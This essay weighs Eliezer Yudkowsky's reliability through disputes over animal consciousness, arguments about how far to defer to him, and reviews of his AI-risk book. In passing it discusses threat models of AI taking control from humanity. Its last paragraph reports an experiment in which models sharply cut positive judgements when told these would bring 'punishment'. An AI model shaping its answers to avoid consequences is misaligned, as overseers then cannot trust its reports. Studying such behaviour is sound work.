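In a debate on Facebook, Yudkowsky said that pigs and nearly all other animals are almost certainly not conscious. He thinks experience requires a certain kind of self-reflection. A pig's brain may run processes like those people feel as emotions, but on his view the pig does not feel them. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* describes a similar argument on Twitter over his claim that chickens and newborn babies are probably not conscious.

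Omnizoid thinks this gets the order of reasoning backwards. Nobody has a well-established theory of consciousness, so he would start with the evidence about particular animals. In people, consciousness goes with fast, irregular activity spread widely across the brain and a network linking the thalamus to the cortex. Other mammals have both. They also get addicted to many of the same drugs and behave much as people do when hurt.

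The philosopher David Pearce raised a different problem in the Facebook debate. He said that blind panic and nightmares are among people's most intense experiences, even though people reflect on themselves very little during them. Yudkowsky replied that he seriously considered the possibility that he was conscious only when he wondered whether he was, although he thought it less likely than not. He also said he would not be very surprised if children became conscious at around six. Omnizoid, who remembers being younger than that, thought a theory with these consequences should be dropped.

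Scientists who express a view widely agree that all mammals are conscious, according to the encyclopedia entry Omnizoid cites. But the commenter with the doctorate noted that Peter Carruthers, a serious philosopher, used to deny animal consciousness because he thought animals could not think about their own thoughts, and later changed his mind. Daniel Dennett's early writing sometimes reads as a denial too, though he later said that chickens and octopuses are conscious. Even Omnizoid gives only a 92% probability that almost all mammals are conscious, 80% for almost all reptiles and 60% for most fish.

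Yudkowsky is therefore probably wrong about pigs, but his confidence is the bigger failing. When Pearce mentioned the experts, Yudkowsky guessed that their evidence was a brain area that lights up when people are sad and that pigs also have. Omnizoid takes this as an admission that Yudkowsky had not read them. The guess left out the research on what separates conscious from unconscious brain activity in general. A LessWrong reader who also disagreed with Yudkowsky about animals was more forgiving, because he had only stated an opinion on social media and never claimed that others should find it convincing.

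### The quarrel over conduct

Yudkowsky answered the passages on the Landauer limit and zombies, but refused to go through the rest because the post opened with personal attacks. He said a basic rule of "epistemic conduct", meaning good practice in finding out what is true, is to make such attacks only after the points that support them. He also wondered whether fake accounts had voted for the post. Omnizoid offered to bet at 19 to 1 that moderators would not find many newly created ones.

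A LessWrong post in September 2023 disputed the rule. Its author agreed that criticising ideas before people is good writing advice, because it keeps a discussion of another subject from turning into a fight. But Omnizoid's subject was Yudkowsky's reliability, and writers commonly state their thesis first. Yudkowsky had opened a 2007 essay by warning readers against the biologist Stephen Jay Gould before giving his reasons. Some commenters answered that many people read only the beginning of a post, so they would see the attack and miss the evidence. That is a good reason to be careful about order, but it doesn't affect whether Omnizoid's examples are sound.

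Omnizoid later softened *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He first wrote that he had come to realise that Yudkowsky's work "was all bullshit", then changed this to say that much of it was "deeply implausible". EA Forum readers heavily upvoted the post, but a commenter on LessWrong reported that it had a score of −24 from 75 votes there. Readers on both sites complained about the tone, but LessWrong readers were more likely to think Yudkowsky was right about zombies and decision theory.

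The EA Forum's moderators moved the post to the Personal Blog section, saying its connection to doing good was unclear. Several users objected that the reliability of someone so influential on AI was plainly relevant to effective altruists. The moderator who had pushed hardest for the move later said he had been wrong, and the team moved the post back to the front page.

### From philosophy to AI

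Omnizoid chose the three topics himself, and three is a small sample. In the comments, he said that he knows roughly six of Yudkowsky's subjects well, and that Yudkowsky was deeply wrong on at least four of them. One LessWrong commenter, who had expected the post to cover failed predictions about politics or AI, doubted that you can learn much about a person's judgement elsewhere from their odd views in philosophy, a notoriously hard subject. He also listed positions of Yudkowsky's that he thought would hold up well, such as the rejection of religion. Omnizoid replied that philosophy was almost the only subject he knew well enough to check.

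Still, Omnizoid's choice of topics is not arbitrary, since Yudkowsky has called himself a decision theorist and is well known for his writing on zombies and consciousness. How much overconfidence on these topics should count against his views on AI depends on whether the same habit of mind is behind both. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Yudkowsky is overconfident about everything and that he is overconfident only on some topics. Suppose also that a critic would find him badly overconfident on any given philosophical topic 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Each such finding would multiply the odds of the first case by 1.5, so three would raise its probability from 50% to about 77%. But Yudkowsky's views on zombies and animals both draw on his general theory of consciousness. If those two count as one finding, the probability is about 69%, and it is lower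 still if Omnizoid picked the worst cases.

The examples suggest a habit that could also affect Yudkowsky's views on AI. He kept his account of zombies after Chalmers corrected it, guessed at what animal researchers would say, and treated disagreement as a sign that people couldn't follow him. Someone who does this loses one of the main ways to find out he is wrong. But Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades on AI risk, so his views on it may be much better informed than his remarks about pigs.

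None of this establishes Omnizoid's conclusion that Yudkowsky's disagreement with experts is "virtually no evidence". For that to be true, Yudkowsky would have to disagree with experts about as often when they are right as when they are wrong. Neither a few cases in which he seems mistaken nor Garfinkel's list of failed forecasts can show this. They are better evidence that his stated confidence is too high. Omnizoid ends his post with a milder view that fits the evidence better, calling Yudkowsky an innovator whose ideas are worth hearing but who isn't a dependable source of true beliefs.

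Omnizoid later took on the AI argument directly, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that the book and Yudkowsky's interviews about it had somewhat improved his opinion of him, but that near-certainty was still unwarranted. He put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and called even that an appalling risk. He reached the figure by multiplying the chances that five possible escapes would all fail:

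| Possible escape | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Omnizoid now seemed to be the overconfident one, since he was more optimistic than the average expert and than several people he respected. Harms accused him of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People who split an event into many steps and give each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. They also tend to stay too hopeful about later steps after imagining that the earlier ones have failed. For example, a world where ordinary training and better alignment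 methods have both failed may also be one where people are bad at heeding warnings.

Omnizoid had anticipated the objection and said that each of his figures already assumed the earlier escapes had failed. The result is still very sensitive to those figures. If the three middle escapes had chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, it would be about 11%, four times as high. Harms also argued that doubts about the authors' confidence don't affect whether the book's thesis is true.

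## How much weight to give him, and what that means for his public role

People on both sides of the dispute believe Yudkowsky is original but overconfident, but newcomers still have to decide how to treat his opinion. In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued about this with Richard Ngo, who then argued about it at much greater length with Rohin Shah. All three thought Yudkowsky's stated credences were too high.

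### Originality and reliable credences

Ngo thought it plainly false that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other informed people. He saw a mixed record as unavoidable for anyone who breaks new ground, since they will get some big things wrong. On a subject as open as AI, he thought deference was mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding them. Ngo proposed scaling down Yudkowsky's credences to correct for overconfidence, then giving the corrected worldview real weight. He preferred this to relying on cautious people who are better calibrated but seldom say anything new.

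Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but treated whether his credences deserve unusual weight as a separate question. He said effective altruists no longer needed persuading to take AI risk seriously, but did need to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He pointed out that the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Other things being equal, he would defer more to a pioneer. But pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are quick to be confident. People who came round later have at least shown that they can change their minds.

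Both points hold, for different purposes. A student choosing what to read can follow Ngo, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs a probability, so Garfinkel's distinction matters. One commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from 2004 to 2014, suggested that people move towards his credences without adopting them, and conclude "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom". The commenter also said people should hear his criticisms of other people's views without deferring to them, because he often seems not to understand those views well. His account of what philosophers believe about zombies fits that complaint.

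Another commenter added that even the best individual judge may do worse than a group of experts combined. Because Yudkowsky's views are so far from those of other experts, he would have to be a better judge than all of them together before his view should outweigh theirs. A third pointed out that Nate Soares, who came to the field much later, holds nearly the same views. As someone noted in reply, this adds little independent support, because Soares would probably not have become head of MIRI if he had disagreed.

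### What the wrong weight would cost

Ngo thought the exact size of the correction would rarely change a decision. He considered a hypothetical organisation whose value depends on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who deferred entirely to Ngo. But suppose a funder assumes Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, which turns 90% into 45%, and gives that figure 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the rest:

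0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

That is about twice the 10% the funder would have used without Yudkowsky. Ngo considered a factor of two negligible compared with the other uncertainties about funding alignment research.

Shah thought the differences were often far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity achieves little if AI then wipes it out anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI would halve the value of that work, while a 99.99% chance would leave only a ten-thousandth of it. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all its pandemic money to AI would therefore reach very different answers depending on which figure it used.

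Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was less extreme, and another commenter suggested about 95%. That commenter thought the higher number left out "miracles", meaning the possibility that some of Yudkowsky's claims were too pessimistic. At 95%, pandemic work keeps 5% of its value, compared with half at 50%.

Ngo replied that a funder can't adopt Yudkowsky's view of the danger without also adopting his view that more money for AI safety would achieve very little. Shah answered that Yudkowsky would still favour some expensive projects, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week studying the arguments.

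The 10,000-fold cut also depends on deferring to Yudkowsky completely. If a funder gives 30% weight to his 99.99% estimate of the risk and 70% to an estimate of 50%, the chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Pandemic work then keeps 35% of its value, compared with 50% if the funder ignores him. Shah's example is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's number outright, but giving it moderate weight reduces the value of pandemic work much less.

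Shah also objected that Ngo's method makes differences in value look too small. If one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming programmes are right and another is 50% sure, the method makes their estimates of the value of deworming differ by a factor of only 1.4. It would also make it hard for any project to look more than ten times as good as another, although effective altruists often look for much larger differences.

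### Dividing resources among worldviews

Ngo then explained that he would work out what each worldview recommends and look for a compromise between the recommendations, rather than average credences. Shah restated this as choosing some people to defer to, giving each a weight, and spending that share of the resources on what each one advises. If a funder had $100 million and gave Yudkowsky a weight of 20%, $20 million would go to projects he favours. Pandemic work could still get money from the other $80 million, even if he thought it was worthless. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, and agreed that most of his own calculations did not apply to it.

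Shah and Ngo still disagreed about how much the weights matter. Shah pointed out that cutting a person's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources. Ngo expected a smaller effect, because each worldview could trade influence over decisions that matter little on that view for influence over those that are crucial on it. He also said that alignment researchers did not know how to use more funding at the time. Shah answered that money is not the only resource. He said that if Yudkowsky's weight doubled from 10% to 20%, twice as many newcomers would start with his ideas, and many of them would go on to do different research.

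Nor did they agree on how to set the weights. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked out. Two people who give nanotechnology a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably both recommend working on its safety, so the difference in their credences hardly affects the advice. Shah agreed that past advice would be the best guide if anybody could assess it. They offered rough scores out of ten, all of them guesses:

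| Basis for judging a person | How easy it is to assess (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for getting the direction right |
| Coherence of worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | No score given |

The failed predictions Garfinkel cites are evidence about Yudkowsky's beliefs. Shah considered beliefs the easiest of these to assess but not a very good guide. Newcomers may have to judge Yudkowsky by his beliefs anyway, because they can hardly tell what would have happened if people had followed his advice for twenty years.

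### Deferring less, and judging arguments

Bensinger wanted a smaller "deference pie" with a relatively large slice for Yudkowsky. He thought effective altruists deferred far too much on nearly everything, from AI to moral philosophy to their own careers, and that almost all of them should spend some time working out their own views. Suppose someone takes 80% of their view of AI risk from other people, and a quarter of that from Yudkowsky, so that he supplies 20% of the total. If they cut deference to 40% and raise his share of it to a third, he supplies about 13%. So Bensinger could rank Yudkowsky among the best people to defer to and still say that people currently defer to him far too much.

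Some commenters objected to discussing Yudkowsky's reliability at all. One wrote that he had set out his arguments at length, so critics should refute those and leave his credibility alone. Garfinkel agreed that examining arguments is more useful overall, and had published several such critiques himself. But people are influenced by those they respect whether or not they mean to be. He said that someone with only ten hours to spend on nanotechnology risk might do best to spend most of that time finding out what various people believe and how much to trust them. But he thought it would be unhealthy if the most engaged people spent more than about a fifth as much effort on track records as on arguments.

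Judging the arguments is also hard for an outsider. Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump* (2023), points out that a small, clever community has spent years developing arguments for AI doom, while no comparable group has worked on the other side. When a sceptical newcomer raises an objection, somebody already has an answer. Members of his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders greatly outnumber full-time critics and so seem to win most exchanges. They added that the same imbalance once existed between defenders of evolution and creationists, so it doesn't show that the better-prepared side is wrong. Sempere, who put the probability of doom at around 10%, counted the imbalance among his reasons for distrusting very high estimates. He wrote that one would ideally gather all the evidence for and against and then weigh it.

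Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is the best example from 2022 of criticism that addresses Yudkowsky's arguments directly. Christiano first agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, that dangerous systems could come soon without any agreed warning, and that governments might respond uselessly even if everyone saw the risk. He then lists his disagreements. For example, he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things from earlier failures. A reader can weigh that point without deciding how far to trust either man.

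Ngo and Garfinkel both recommended Christiano's post over Garfinkel's own. Ngo added that Christiano's list of agreements with Yudkowsky reflected well on Yudkowsky's record, since many other researchers probably accepted those points too. The EA Forum post *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky* praised Christiano's reply but said it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of *AGI Ruin*, which had drawn attention to the subject. The post also expressed a little sadness that the piece it agreed with most was not the one that got the most attention.

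### What a public advocate needs

People who campaign on AI risk also have to consider whether they want Yudkowsky as their best-known spokesman. Calibration is only part of that decision, because a spokesman who puts the danger at 99% when 20% would be reasonable can still be right that governments should act, and a perfectly calibrated one can fail to convince anyone. The decision also depends on whether his main claims are sound, whether listeners come to believe them, and whether being associated with him makes other people's warnings easier to dismiss.

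Overconfidence can still do harm. Garfinkel thought that stating extreme credences without strong and clear reasons leads some people to dismiss the whole subject, and that people who admit uncertainty often find it easier to be taken seriously. He did not want anybody to understate their fears, which he thought would be dishonest and corrosive. He also saw a small risk that someone convinced of imminent doom would do something drastic and harmful.

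Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's effect on the world had probably been very positive so far, but that this was not much of a reason to defer to him. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his judgement would be just as good. A commenter objected that choosing to publish showed Yudkowsky knew what was important. That is a fair point about his sense of priorities, but it is little evidence that his probabilities are right.

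The thread's evidence about his influence is mostly anecdotal. Shah had heard several machine learning researchers speak of "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and wondered how many people had dismissed AI risk because they found him off-putting. He also asked how many researchers would have taken up alignment without him, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's talks might have reached them anyway.

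Commenters argued in more detail about Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By Gwern Branwen's account, Karnofsky saw no real problem when he first came across MIRI's ideas in 2007. He later thought people could avoid the danger by building AI as a tool that does not act on its own. After moving to San Francisco, he found that the experts he had expected to have good answers to MIRI had barely thought about the question. He later oversaw millions of dollars in grants to MIRI and other AI safety groups. Branwen said Karnofsky himself credited the community around MIRI and Yudkowsky.

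Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, and thought a better advocate would have won Karnofsky over about four years sooner. He attributed Karnofsky's change of mind to *Superintelligence* and to conversations with AI researchers outside the rationalist community. Karnofsky had written that the book's message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully than the arguments MIRI had been making "without much success". This supports both commenters, because Yudkowsky and MIRI made the case early and Bostrom presented it better. Bostrom did not simply borrow the case from them. Another commenter found a 1998 message in which Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent AI need not be moral.

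### The book and its reviewers

In a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky argued that a proposed six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems was not enough. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. How much risk of war governments should accept to enforce such a halt depends heavily on how likely extinction is without it, so his calibration matters more here than it would for a general plea for caution.

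In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the first reactions to the book were far apart. The physicist Max Tegmark called it "the most important book of the decade", while the New York Times likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth was somewhere in between.

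Several reviewers of the book brought up its authors' past. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentioned Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast, the first example on Garfinkel's list, but added that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, opened with "Death with Dignity", by then more than three years old. Bensinger had already called that essay a poor way to introduce people to the idea, though he agreed with its forecast. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that the only question that matters about a claim this serious is whether it is correct.

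The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book "third-rate sci-fi" and named two people whom Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired: Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist whose group is accused of leading to several murders. An author does not choose his readers, and neither case is evidence about AI, but other people who warn about AI may have to answer for such connections too.

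People who already took AI risk seriously also criticized the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also less coherent, with premises they never fully explain. The reviewer in the EA Forum post *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had hoped for a clear account of why experts are worried and did not find one. Transformer's reviewer, in *Book Review*, wanted the book to be a wake-up call but called it "a chore to read". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thought parts of it were strong and recommended it to people who had only heard others scoff at the idea. These critics mostly objected to the explanations and the prose, which better calibration would not fix.

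Yudkowsky has also convinced some people that superintelligence is possible, only for them to set out to build it, which he did not intend. According to The Spectator, he helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman has called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer describes his warnings about the power of AI as "intoxicating" as well as alarming. A count of the people he has convinced that AI will be powerful would include some who, in his view, have made the danger worse.

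These reviews are poor evidence of how the book affected public opinion. Reviewers are not typical readers, and sales figures include buyers who already agreed. LessWrong users were wondering how outsiders had reacted, which prompted one reader to write *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. Even he had picked up the book because of a review by Scott Alexander, a blogger well known among rationalists. To measure Yudkowsky's effect, researchers would have to survey people before and after they read him, and compare them with people who read the same argument by someone else. Otherwise they could easily credit him with a change caused by news about AI.

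Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says the reviewer did become somewhat more worried after first reviewing the book, but because of an experiment. AI models that gave positive judgements about 74% of the time did so only 3% of the time once they were told that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". He thought this suggested that the models were acting on the consequences they expected, which he called a gesture towards having goals. His opinion of the book's prose did not change.
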